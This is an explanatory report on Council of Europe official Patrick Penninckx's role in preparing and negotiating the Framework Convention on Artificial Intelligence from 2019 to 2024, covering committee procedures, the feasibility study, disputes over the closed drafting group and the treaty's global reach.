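# Patrick Penninckx and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, 2019–2024

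## What the secretariat does, and Penninckx's place in it

Patrick Penninckx is a retired official of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. He headed its department responsible for artificial intelligence while two committees prepared and negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". The convention, which dates from 17 May 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It sets general duties meant to keep the use of AI consistent with the values named in its title, and leaves each party to carry them out through its own law.

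Penninckx belonged to the secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare a committee's papers, meetings and reports. He did not represent any of the states that made the treaty. How much a secretariat official can shape a treaty depends on what the rules allow staff to do and on the official's position within the secretariat.

### How a Council of Europe treaty is made

A treaty begins when the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, asks a committee to look into a subject and gives it terms of reference. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2011)24 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2011), the Secretary General, who leads the organisation's staff, presents these terms and the ministers approve them, normally for two years at most. The terms must include tasks and a completion date, and the ministers also receive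 figures for the committee's budget and staff.

The ministers adopted the first AI mandate on 11 September 2019, asking the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to find out whether a binding treaty was feasible. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022. It drafted and negotiated the convention, according to the Council of Europe's overview of its AI work.

State delegations do the negotiating. Each government picks its own representative, who should hold the highest possible rank in the field. It may send several people, but only one can vote. In the CAI, the 46 member states sat with five observer states (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States), the European Union and six other countries (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay). Another 68 representatives came from civil society, universities and industry, and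 their access to the drafting was later disputed.

Once a draft exists, the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gives an opinion on it. The ministers then adopt the text. Adoption fixes the wording, but a state becomes a party only when it signs and then ratifies the convention, which usually requires approval at home. This last stage is slow, and the staff keep working on it long after negotiations end. The Council of Europe (2026) counted nearly a hundred activities to publicise the convention and promote its signature and ratification in the run-up to the first meeting of a new committee on digital technologies in April 2026.

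### What the staff may and may not do

Formally, the staff's powers belong to the Secretary General, and lower officials exercise them by delegation. These powers are wider than the word "secretariat" suggests. The Secretary General supplies the committee's secretary and other staff, convenes the meetings, draws up the draft agenda in close consultation with the chair, prepares the documents for discussion and drafts the meeting reports. The Secretary General or a representative may speak on any subject under discussion at any time. A committee may also ask the Secretary General for a report on any question relevant to its work.

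The staff have no vote; only members whom governments have designated take part in decisions. The committee adopts its own agenda and elects its own chair for a one-year term, renewable once. An ad hoc committee such as the CAHAI does not vote on matters of substance. Its members seek a unanimous recommendation and, if they cannot reach one, make a majority recommendation and record the dissent. The Bureau, a small group of members who help the chair between meetings, may not decide substantive questions on the committee's behalf.

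The secretariat still has plenty of room for influence. Under Council of Europe rules, a document that requires a decision may come from the secretariat as well as from a member, and members should receive it at least three weeks before the meeting. Whoever writes the document chooses the starting point for discussion, and delegates who dislike it have to argue for a different one. This influence leaves little trace because the committees meet in private and their reports mainly record what members decided, not which official drafted each paper.

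The CAHAI's first meeting, in Strasbourg on 18–20 November 2019, illustrates the division of labour. According to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019), which the secretariat prepared, the staff briefed delegates on the election procedure and the organisation's existing AI work. The delegates then adopted a paper on working methods and told the secretariat to invite further contributions, on a template, by 16 December. They also asked it to keep an inventory of the Council of Europe's AI activities up to date. They gave the largest job to the Bureau, "with the support of the Secretariat". It was to map the law that already applied to AI, the work of other organisations, and the technology's risks and opportunities, to provide material for the feasibility study. With only two plenary meetings planned for 2020, much of this work had to be done outside the plenary.

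Applications from outside organisations were handled in the same way. The Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2019) records that at the Bureau's first meeting, on 19 November, the staff explained the rules for admitting observers and described the organisations that had applied. The Bureau members discussed judging applicants by how representative they were, what they could contribute, and whether they had worked with the Council of Europe or similar bodies before. The full committee adopted those criteria the next day and invited the applicants to its next meeting as guests.

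Russia, then still a member state, made a more delicate request. In a letter of 19 November, its delegation asked for a "special status" that would let it attend Bureau meetings. The Bureau asked the secretariat to obtain a legal opinion. Before the plenary closed on 20 November, the states in the CAHAI took note of advice from the organisation's chief legal adviser and decided, in principle, to let member states outside the Bureau join its work without a vote and at their own expense. They admitted Russia to the January 2020 Bureau meeting, together with Armenia, Azerbaijan, the Netherlands and Spain.

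Neither report names Penninckx. He may still have been at the meeting, since the Bureau's report records that the secretariat members introduced themselves but does not name any of them. These two reports are not enough to credit him personally with the secretariat's work there.

### The chain of responsibility

The officials named in the plenary report were more senior. Jan Kleijssen, Director of Information Society and Action against Crime, and Claudia Luciani, Director of Human Dignity, Equality and Governance, presided together until the committee elected a chair on the first afternoon. Kleijssen was Penninckx's superior. Luciani ran a directorate in the organisation's democracy branch, so Penninckx's branch was not solely responsible for the CAHAI. Kleijssen continued to speak for the staff. The Council of Europe's *Liste des décisions et rapport abrégé* (2021) records opening remarks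 by him and the CAHAI's chair at the online meeting of the CAHAI's group on legal frameworks on 10–11 February 2021.

Penninckx was one level below, as head of the Information Society Department in the Directorate General of Human Rights and Rule of Law. According to the Council of Europe's undated official biography, *Patrick Penninckx*, he coordinates standard setting and cooperation on media, internet governance, data protection, cybercrime and artificial intelligence, and looks after partnerships with business. He previously worked in human resources at the organisation, where he oversaw the move to a competency-based personnel policy. He has degrees in political science and education from the University of Leuven.

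The biography's heading gives Penninckx's title as "Director" of the department, which could be confused with Kleijssen's post. The committee's papers always list him as head of department, so that is the safer title.

AI seems to have been added to the portfolio fairly late. SEEDIG, a regional forum on internet governance in south-eastern Europe, published biographies of Penninckx for two of its events. The earlier one credited him with 25 years at the Council of Europe and gave the same list of fields without AI. The biography for the 2020 event, *Patrick Penninckx*, credited him with 30 years and included AI. The change fits the start of the CAHAI's work in 2019, though conference biographies are imprecise evidence for dates.

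Staff below the head of department ran the committee from day to day. Kristian Bartholin, a Danish lawyer, was Secretary of the CAI from 2022 and headed the Digital Development Unit, according to the OECD's speaker biography, *Kristian Bartholin*. From 2012 to 2020 he worked on counter-terrorism at the Council of Europe, as co-secretary of the committee for that field. Before that he was co-secretary of its committee on crime problems, so he came to the AI negotiations with long experience of serving committees of states. The unit's name and subject suggest that it belonged to Penninckx's department, but the committee papers contain no organisation chart to confirm this.

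The chairs stood outside this hierarchy. In November 2019 the delegates elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia to chair the CAHAI. Thomas Schneider, an ambassador and vice-director of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, joined the CAHAI's Bureau at the same meeting and later chaired the CAI. Both were state representatives who owed their positions to other delegates. A chair conducts the proceedings, sums up the conclusions and keeps the right to vote as a member, none of which a head of department can do.

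### Where Penninckx appears in the participant lists

The CAI published a list of participants for its plenary meetings, with Council of Europe staff at the end. These lists are the most direct evidence of Penninckx's place in the organisation during the negotiations. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for the third plenary, on 11–13 January 2023, places him beside Kleijssen under the directorate general, as head of department. The "Secretariat of the CAI" has a separate heading further down, with Bartholin as secretary, Louise Riondel as co-secretary, Vadim Pak as administrator, an assistant and a trainee. Luciani also appears in the list, under the directorate general for democracy.

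In another list from later that year, the Council of Europe (2023) named Hanne Juncher as the director in Kleijssen's old post and did not include Penninckx. It listed Kleijssen under civil society organisations, as he was now on the advisory board of ALLAI, a non-governmental organisation whose president, Catelijne Muller, had addressed the CAHAI's opening session in 2019.

Penninckx returned for the last part of the negotiations. The Council of Europe (2024) listed him under Juncher at the ninth plenary, on 23–26 January 2024, again separately from Bartholin's team. The Council of Europe (2024) also listed him at the tenth plenary, on 11–14 March, where the delegations agreed the text. That second list still has him as head of the "Information Society Department", but it puts a trainee on the next line in the "Digital Development and Governance Department", so the department was evidently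 changing its name that spring. A later conference biography, Boussias Events' *Patrick Penninckx*, describes him as head of the department under both names.

Penninckx does not appear in another list from the Council of Europe (2024), which names Juncher as the only official from the directorate general outside the CAI secretariat. By the fourteenth plenary, on 3–5 November 2025, everyone in the line except Juncher had been replaced. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) gives Matthias Kloth as head of Digital Governance and Sport, Albina Ovcearenco as Secretary of the CAI and Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as its chair.

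An entry on such a list is evidence that someone took part in a meeting, but not of what they said there, and someone missing from the list may still have worked on the text between meetings. All three lists that include Penninckx place him with the management rather than with the committee's own secretariat. This most likely means that Bartholin's team prepared the CAI's papers and Penninckx oversaw the department behind them, but the lists do not show how closely he read or changed those papers.

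The European Seniors' Union, an association of older people's organisations close to the European People's Party, elected Penninckx Secretary General at a presidium meeting on 15–16 May 2024, just before ministers adopted the convention. Its president announced the result that July, according to the union's *ESU Online Conference* (2024). In the union's *Interview with Patrick Penninckx* (2025), he said he had taken on the voluntary position after retiring from the Council of Europe. The union's home page still listed him as Secretary General in June 2026.

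## Showing that a treaty was feasible: the CAHAI, 2019–2021

The Council of Europe took just over two and a half years to get from a first political agreement on AI to a list of what a treaty might contain. In Helsinki on 17 May 2019, the member states' foreign ministers agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. According to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), they thought the technology's fast development made this necessary. On 11 September the Committee of Ministers assigned the task to the CAHAI. The new committee had to consult widely and take account of existing treaties, other organisations' work and a gender perspective, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes Ad Hoc Committee on AI*.

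The ministers' term, "legal framework", is broader than "treaty" because it can include non-binding recommendations and guidelines. In 2019, therefore, the member states had agreed to little more than studying the question.

### Finding out what law already applied

Outside experts did much of the mapping that delegates had asked for at the first meeting. Alessandro Mantelero of the University of Turin analysed the binding international instruments, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI, and Catelijne Muller reported on the technology's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The CAHAI drew on all this work in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020).

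Ienca and Vayena found that ethics guidelines shared general principles but differed sharply on practice. Transparency was the most common principle, but it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, opening training data to auditors or something else.

The CAHAI also surveyed its own members, observers and participants. Thirty member states had an AI strategy or policy, but only four had adopted legal rules for specific AI systems, in areas such as the testing of self-driving cars. A treaty would therefore have to come before most national law on AI, and there were few statutes to harmonise.

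Three working groups did the detailed work between plenary meetings. Wolfgang Teves of Germany and Zoltán Turbék of Hungary led the Policy Development Group, which contributed to the feasibility study. The Legal Frameworks Group, which Peggy Valcke of Belgium co-chaired, worked out what a binding instrument could contain. Victoria Alsina and Andrey Neznamov led the Consultations and Outreach Group, which ran the public consultation. The outreach group had 13 representatives of member states and ten participants and observers, according to the Council of Europe.

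Penninckx appears briefly in the record of this period. He gave opening remarks at the fourth plenary, held online on 26 February 2021, but the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021) notes only that the committee thanked him for them. Delegates at the meeting told the policy and legal groups to concentrate on the main elements of a framework and, where possible, to indicate whether each element suited a binding or a non-binding text, and why.

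### The gaps in existing law

The CAHAI adopted the feasibility study at its third plenary, on 15–17 December 2020. More than 200 people took part online, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*.

The committee accepted that there was "no legal vacuum", because the European Convention on Human Rights applies whatever technology a government or company uses. But it doubted whether rules written before AI was widespread could protect people well enough.

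One difficulty was that existing rights are very general. The right to a fair trial does not specify whether a defendant may inspect and challenge evidence produced by an AI system, and judges could disagree. The European Court of Human Rights could not yet settle such questions, as it had no case law specifically on AI and the CAHAI knew of no relevant case pending.

Some safeguards also lacked an explicit legal basis, including human oversight, technical robustness and the ability to get an explanation of a decision. The closest existing instrument was Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty. However, it covers only personal data, and its protection against automated decisions applies only to those made by a machine alone. If an official glances hurriedly at the machine's output before approving it, that protection might no longer apply.

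Discrimination law had a similar weakness. It usually protects people on listed grounds such as gender or ethnicity, but an AI system can sort customers into new groups that match none of these grounds and consistently charge one group more. Harm to society as a whole was even harder to bring before a court. People can sue when their own rights have been violated, but the legal route is much less developed for someone who thinks AI has damaged an election or the independence of the courts.

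The committee also argued on economic grounds that developers did not know which rules they had to meet, and that differences between countries could hold back trade in AI products. This gave governments mainly interested in innovation a reason to support common rules.

The case for new law was strongest on oversight and explanation, where the committee could point to specific limits in the existing texts. It was weaker on general rights, because the CAHAI itself thought the Strasbourg court might well interpret existing rights to cover some of the new problems. With a new instrument, people would not have to wait for a suitable case, but the committee could not show that the courts would fail to protect them without one.

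### Choosing a legal form

The CAHAI first considered amending existing treaties. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would show the strongest commitment, and new rights would not depend on someone bringing the right case. But a protocol was poorly suited to detailed requirements, it would bind only the states that ratified it, and the court already had too many cases. Updating Convention 108+ would use the data protection authorities that already enforced it, but the convention's scope was too narrow, and states had finished revising it only in 2018. The committee also considered doing both, with principles in the protocol and duties in the updated convention, but this would take a long time.

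A new treaty could cover the whole subject, as either a convention or a framework convention. A convention usually creates fairly specific rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets out general duties. Both bind states equally under international law, but people generally cannot rely on a framework convention in court until their own state has passed laws to implement it.

The choice between a convention with specific rules and a framework convention depended on how much detail governments would accept. Specific rules would give people stronger protection and companies more certainty, but they might deter states from joining or, if many did join, hold back useful research. A framework convention reduced both risks and allowed parties to add detailed protocols later, but it left governments wide discretion and might lead to a more complicated set of rules.

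Governments can quickly revise non-binding texts such as recommendations and codes of conduct, and organisations can build them into their purchasing and auditing. The CAHAI still judged these texts insufficient on their own because they had no effective means of enforcement. A company's promise to regulate itself does not fulfil a state's duty to protect human rights.

The committee eventually favoured combining a binding treaty, which would set general principles for all sectors, with further binding or non-binding instruments for particular fields. It wanted the treaty to avoid excessive detail so that it would not date quickly. The committee worded its conclusions cautiously, writing that a suitable framework would "likely" combine binding and non-binding instruments and telling the ministers in the final paragraph that it "could include" a binding one.

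Summaries can easily lose that caution. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) reported the study's conclusion and added flatly that a new legal framework was needed. Their guide for general readers, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, came from the Alan Turing Institute, but it is not an outside assessment, because David Leslie also sat on the CAHAI's Bureau for the United Kingdom. Some delegates clearly cared about the exact wording, since in February 2021 one delegation had the minutes of the December meeting amended to match the study's final paragraph.

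The committee showed that a treaty was feasible only in the sense that the Council of Europe had suitable legal forms and a plausible reason to use one. It could not show that states would join, and it acknowledged that a government may vote for a convention, sign it and still never ratify it. One of its examples was a Council of Europe convention on product liability that had not entered into force.

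### The consultation and the Hamburg decision

The public consultation ran from 30 March to 29 April 2021. It drew 260 submissions, 234 of them from organisations and institutions based in Europe, according to *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL had encouraged people to take part, and its answering guide (ECNL, 2021) offered model answers to the survey questions. This is normal campaigning, but it means the responses show what organised and interested groups wanted rather than what the public as a whole thought. They also give little evidence of opinion outside Europe.

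Meeting in Hamburg on 21 May 2021, before the committee's consultation group had produced its draft analysis, the foreign ministers decided to give priority to work on a legal framework. They asked their deputies to consider every option but to focus on a binding instrument covering all sectors, with other instruments for particular fields. They also wanted negotiations on the binding instrument to start by May 2022. The Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021) quotes the decision in a reply to the Parliamentary Assembly, which had asked for a binding instrument the previous October.

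The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) is dated 17 June, almost four weeks after Hamburg. Ministers may have heard about the responses informally, but the timing suggests that the consultation had more chance to influence the treaty's contents than the decision to aim for one. The feasibility study had a clearer influence, as the ministers' preferred combination closely matched the CAHAI's.

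### The elements document

The CAHAI's policy and legal groups drafted its final paper, taking the consultation results into account, and the committee adopted it at its sixth plenary, from 30 November to 2 December 2021. In the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), the committee dropped much of its earlier caution and said the framework should be a legally binding instrument.

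The committee wanted the treaty to cover the development, design and application of AI by both public bodies and private companies. Riskier systems would carry greater duties, and states would classify systems by risk, for example as low, high or unacceptable. For the worst cases, the treaty should allow a full or partial ban. The committee named two uses that might need special attention: biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance, and social scoring that decides who gets essential services. A ban would require objective evidence of an unacceptable risk, and could be used only if no other remedy would be as effective. States should be able to lift it if the risk fell.

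People affected by significant AI decisions would have a right to know that a system was involved and to seek a remedy from a national authority. In the public sector, they would normally also have a right to human review. The paper called for whistle-blower protection and proposed that states consider independent supervisory authorities. The committee tended to favour giving individuals some rights directly, where feasible and necessary, as well as placing duties on states. This went further than the typical framework convention described in the feasibility study.

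The CAHAI kept its method for assessing risks, HUDERIA, outside the binding text. An assessor would identify the risks, estimate how likely and severe they were, establish who was responsible for managing them, and then reduce and monitor them. Every system would get an initial review, but only those with clear signs of risk would need the full assessment.

National defence was outside the Council of Europe's remit under its Statute, but the CAHAI left open the large question of whether a treaty could cover national security or technology with both civilian and military uses. It recommended that the negotiators consider this further.

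### Penninckx's case for a treaty

Eleven days before that last plenary opened, Penninckx presented the organisation's work on AI to the Fondation René Cassin, a human rights institute in Strasbourg. *Présentation des activités du Conseil de l’Europe en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (Penninckx, 2021) is his fullest known account of the subject. It consists of prepared speaking notes in French, so he may have left parts out or changed them when he spoke.

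The notes also follow the committee's papers closely. Their opening list of dangers, from discrimination and surveillance to election interference, nearly matches the one in the feasibility study. The notes are best read as the institution's case, which Penninckx was willing to make under his own name. They contain little personal material beyond a mention that he had represented the Council of Europe at a forum of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that October.

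He presented the CAHAI as unusually broad, with 129 representatives:

| Group | Number |
|---|---:|
| Council of Europe member states | 47 |
| Observer states | 6 |
| Council of Europe bodies | 24 |
| International organisations | 9 |
| Internet companies | 26 |
| Human rights, civil society and academic organisations | 17 |

The "internet companies" probably included trade associations and technical bodies, because the notes list 14 companies and 11 such bodies as the organisation's digital partners. On these figures, industry had more places than civil society and universities combined. The total includes everyone who could be heard, but only the 47 member states, as full members of the committee, could decide.

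Penninckx gave examples of harm that had already happened. Amazon had used a recruitment system that scored CVs from one to five. The system had learned from ten years of employee profiles, most of them men's, and gave women lower marks for technical jobs. Amazon stopped using it in 2017, according to the notes. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused 26,000 parents of claiming child benefits fraudulently. About 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, which led to unemployment, bankruptcies and divorces. Penninckx attributed the error to a flawed AI system.

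He used predictive policing to explain how bias can reinforce itself. The software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. If police have watched a minority group more closely than others, the records will contain more of that group's offences. The software then directs still more police attention towards the group.

These examples all show that AI can seriously damage people's lives, but some support a treaty more strongly than others. The Dutch case involved a public authority, which any human rights treaty would be expected to cover. Amazon's tool would be relevant only if the treaty also covered private companies, as the CAHAI wanted. Penninckx connected discrimination and predictive policing to articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, so the examples are better evidence that existing rights are hard to apply to AI than that rights are missing.

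Penninckx's main argument against relying on ethics guidelines was that compliance depends on goodwill alone. The CAHAI had said almost the same in its feasibility study. This is right about legal force, since nobody can sue a company for breaking a guideline it never had to follow. But the CAHAI noted that public bodies can demand compliance when they buy AI systems, and that certification and audits can make promises easier to check. A treaty also depends on goodwill, because governments have to choose to ratify it.

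### The Oviedo analogy

Penninckx answered the fear that a treaty would hold back innovation by pointing to the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine. He argued that Oviedo had set clear limits, such as bans on human cloning and on creating human embryos for research, without ending research in the field. He thought it very likely that the Council of Europe could propose something similar for AI.

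The comparison works well as an argument about legal form. The Oviedo Convention shows that the Council of Europe can write binding rules for a fast-moving science by starting with general principles and adding protocols on particular subjects. The ban on cloning is in one of those protocols. The CAHAI cited Oviedo as a possible model for this reason, and later suggested borrowing from its article on public debate.

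The Oviedo Convention is much weaker as evidence about innovation. Several large states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, never ratified it, so the research that continued there is not evidence that the convention's limits were harmless. The notes also do not compare research in countries that joined and countries that did not.

The Oviedo Convention's appeal lay in its clear prohibitions, but a short list of forbidden acts is harder to draw up for AI. Creating an embryo for research is a specific act that a regulator can recognise, whereas "AI" covers many techniques, and the same system may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The CAHAI had not agreed on such a list when Penninckx spoke, and his own notes describe AI "red lines" as still under study and the subject of an important political debate. The final paper offered only the possibility of bans, with exceptions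 and a way to reverse them.

### Which risks he thought mattered

Penninckx wanted regulation to prevent present harms such as bias, discrimination and violations of privacy and free expression, rather than be built around the fear that artificial consciousness might emerge in the next 10 or 20 years. He called fears of conscious, autonomous AI turning against humans "purely speculative" and associated them with science fiction. Citing unnamed experts, he said that imitating human or even animal cognition would require new discoveries in basic research, not just improvements to existing machine learning.

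This view dates from 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. AI systems have since become far more capable, although capability is not evidence of consciousness. The notes' age matters less than their link between consciousness and autonomy. A system does not need to be conscious to act in ways its operators did not intend, or to be hard to stop. Someone could accept everything Penninckx said about consciousness and still worry about losing control of AI, a risk the notes do not cover separately.

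His list of present dangers included one threat to life, autonomous weapons. But the treaty he was defending excluded national defence, so these weapons fell largely outside its scope.

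## Negotiating the text: the CAI, 2022–2023

The CAI began work in January 2022 with a harder job than the CAHAI's. In its terms of reference, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, the Council of Europe's ministers instructed it to "establish an international negotiation process" and deliver a legal instrument by 15 November 2023.

The ministers had not yet fully committed to a treaty, writing only that the framework "can be composed of" a binding instrument and others. The CAI first met in April 2022 and unanimously recommended a binding text. Hernández Ramos (2025) recounts in *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention* that the ministers welcomed this on 20 May. The delegations had no draft to discuss yet, but the ministers already wanted the instrument to focus on general common principles, support innovation and be open to states outside the organisation. Their formal request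 followed on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

Penninckx described the committee's work at a Leuven University summer school on 16 September 2022, five days before its second plenary. In its summary of the talk, the Council of Europe described the CAI's mandate as "to elaborate potential elements" of a legal framework. This is close to the CAHAI's old terms of reference, in which the Council had asked for a study of "the feasibility and potential elements" of a framework. The difference between listing elements and negotiating a text matters because a committee can leave disagreements open in a list but has to settle them to agree on one text.

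The summary writer may well have made the mistake. According to the same summary, Penninckx outlined a new legal instrument then in preparation, so he knew drafting had started. In his slides, *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Penninckx (2024) later used the older wording correctly, to describe the CAHAI.

### From the zero draft to the second reading

The CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, and the secretariat wrote the first text, known as the zero draft, and circulated it in summer 2022. The committee's reports do not name the officials who worked on it.

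According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the September 2022 plenary, the draft included most of the ideas in the CAHAI's elements document, among them a right to human review. It also defined some practices that states might prohibit, such as certain kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring.

The European Union was not ready to negotiate because it was still working on its AI Act, a detailed law on AI systems sold or used in the EU, and did not want the treaty to conflict with it. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the European Commission wrote to EU governments in August, telling them to hold back from the negotiations. At the September plenary, the EU delegation said that until the Commission had a mandate, it and the EU's member states could only ask questions, not take official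 positions. EU countries made up 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, so the others could negotiate little without them.

In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) found from interviews that Commission officials had deliberately slowed the negotiations. The Commission received its negotiating mandate in November 2022. Meanwhile, in a statement published by AlgorithmWatch, civil society groups objected to an EU proposal to begin with less important provisions such as the preamble. The committee did much the same in January and February 2023, working on the final clauses, the preamble and the follow-up mechanism and leaving the more contested chapters until later.

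After that the work went faster. The CAI held six plenaries in 2023, two more than the ministers had planned. Delegations completed the first reading, a discussion of every chapter, at the meeting of 31 May to 2 June. *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the main open questions as the treaty's scope, how detailed its obligations should be, and how to identify and reduce risks. The CAI published a working draft on 7 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

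By then the EU's diplomats expected the timetable to slip. In September the Council of Europe was already giving March 2024 as the completion date, and 15 November passed without a finished treaty. The committee could continue despite the delay because the ministers had provisionally approved its work until the end of 2024. Delegations finished the second reading in December. The Council of Europe (2023) published the resulting draft on 18 December as the basis for a third and final reading, with every provision still open to reservations.

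### The case for a treaty open to the world

At Leuven, Penninckx suggested that the new instrument could become a global standard like the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2001 and opened to countries outside Europe. By January 2024, 68 countries on five continents had ratified that convention, according to reframe[Tech]'s *Three facts about the Council of Europe's international negotiations* (2024).

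Other senior officials made the same comparison. Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) reports that Bjørn Berge, the Deputy Secretary General, had used it at the CAI's opening meeting in April 2022. Kleijssen, then Penninckx's superior, repeated it to the delegates a few days after the Leuven talk and added that there was a rare "window of opportunity" for setting standards.

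Penninckx used the same phrase at the plenary of 1–3 February 2023. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), he had in mind the summit of heads of state and government in Reykjavik that May. He used it again in a December slide deck, *Council of Europe AI policies* (Penninckx, 2023), for standards with a "potential global reach". He pointed out that all five observer states and five other non-member states had joined the negotiations.

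The slides do not include a reason why the window might close, but Kleijssen had given one in 2022, when he warned that states with no respect for democracy or human rights could set the global benchmark instead.

Penninckx briefed members of the European Parliament from several political groups on 14 September 2023. The Council of Europe's short summary covers the CAI's mandate, its cooperation with the EU, the outline of the convention, and ways to reduce the harm AI might do to human rights. It does not mention the Budapest Convention or a global standard, so the briefing is not good evidence of his views on either.

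The Budapest Convention shows that countries far from Europe will join a Council of Europe treaty on technology. But its parties must help one another obtain electronic evidence, so a government that joins gets help with its own criminal investigations, whereas joining a treaty on AI and human rights mainly means accepting limits on itself. The Budapest Convention took more than twenty years to reach 68 ratifications. In 2026 the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories to the AI convention, including all the G7 countries, but only one ratification, by the EU in May.

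### What global reach cost

There were strong reasons to include the United States, Canada and Japan. Many of the largest AI companies are American, and a treaty without the United States would place no duties on its government's use of AI. Hoxtell found that the Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on responsible government use, partly because of its rivalry with China. In Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), civil society groups also supported a global convention but asked the negotiators to treat the CAHAI's elements document as a baseline.

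The drawback was a less detailed text. Hernández Ramos, who later chaired the CAI, argues that European governments could not expect the others to give up their legal traditions. His examples of differences are the European practices of applying some human rights duties between private parties and requiring restrictions on rights to be proportionate. He overstates the second difference, since courts in Canada and Israel also use proportionality. But his main point is plausible: countries with different bills of rights will find it easier to agree on principles than on precisely worded individual rights.

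Time pressure also kept the text general. The negotiators had about a year and a half. Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation but was speaking in a personal capacity, explained in EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025) that negotiators need more time if they want to be more specific.

The provisions on bans, for example, lost detail. The zero draft had defined some practices that states might prohibit, but the convention presented in Penninckx's December 2023 slides named no "red lines" and left the decision to each country's authorities. Some EU countries shared responsibility for such changes with the non-European states. Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain and several others among those that preferred wide participation to an ambitious text.

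EU governments could accept a weaker convention because the AI Act would bind them anyway. Most of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU had no comparable law, so people living there had more to lose from vague wording. The disagreement about how far the treaty should cover private companies continued into 2024.

### The closed drafting group

Another dispute was about who could help write the text. At its September 2022 plenary, the CAI set up a drafting group of "potential Parties" to the convention, meaning states and the EU. The group started work in January 2023.

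The United States had proposed it, with support from Canada and the United Kingdom, according to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, the International Chamber of Commerce's (ICC) report on the January meeting. The ICC, which attended as an observer, wrote that the committee had never formally approved the proposal but that the minutes presented it as approved. Statewatch quotes a more serious allegation from Euractiv, whose anonymous sources claimed that the United States had pressured the secretariat. They thought the secretariat gave way because the organisation wanted the United States to sign its treaty.

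The official papers contradict the claim that there was no decision. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) includes the drafting group and is dated the last day of the September meeting, when the delegates adopted it. Both accounts could still be partly right, because a committee can reach a decision without a vote if the chair sums up and nobody objects. ICC and Statewatch do not name Penninckx in connection with the minutes, although the staff responsible for them probably worked in his department.

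In January, six organisations asked the CAI to reconsider and let them join the group, or at least watch it work. They included AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that plenary, four member states supported letting them observe more closely. ICC reported that the United Kingdom and the EU then argued for keeping the decision, and that the other countries agreed.

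Schneider replied that involving outside organisations in a treaty did not mean opening every discussion to them. He proposed holding a plenary before and after each drafting session. Observers could comment and suggest wording at the first plenary. The drafting group would then revise the text and, within a few days, send everyone the new version with an explanation of the changes. Observers could respond in writing and again at the next plenary.

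Governments also wanted to speak frankly. In February, Schneider told the plenary that delegates had to be able to take positions without being quoted in public. Officials gave Hoxtell similar reasons, adding that a smaller group would work faster and that countries' positions had been leaking. The "recent" leaks Schneider complained of in February led the secretariat to classify the committee's documents as "confidential" instead of "restricted", but they can hardly explain a decision made in September. At the February plenary, the CAI also decided to publish the revised zero draft, so the public could read the starting text but not follow the negotiations over it.

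Critics saw the closed group as a step back from the CAHAI. In *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, published on Verfassungsblog, Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes pointed out that civil society had taken part in all of the CAHAI's meetings and contributed suggestions. The CAI's terms of reference gave the critics some support, since ministers had asked for an "inclusive consultation process", though governments can consult an organisation without letting it help draft the text.

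The rule also let the United States and Canada, which had no vote in the CAI, join the drafting group because they might become parties. It excluded the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, who could send representatives to the plenaries.

Observers commented on all the substantive chapters during the first reading, but Hoxtell found that they had little time to study new drafts and that the confidentiality rules made it hard to consult their own members. Some repeated their comments aloud in the plenary to make sure delegates had noted them. A government official told Hoxtell that the observers' arguments had still affected negotiating positions and wording, especially in the explanatory report published with the treaty.

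### The 68 observers and the company partnership

Penninckx described outside participation much more favourably on 21 May 2024, four days after the ministers adopted the convention. In his slides for a workshop with technology companies and their associations, he wrote that there had been "extensive involvement" of civil society, academia and industry in both the CAHAI and the CAI. Schneider had used the same phrase in January 2023, but only about the CAHAI.

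Penninckx's claim is fair for the plenaries, where observers could attend, speak and propose wording. It is misleading about the drafting, because the slides leave out the fact that observers were not in the group that wrote the text.

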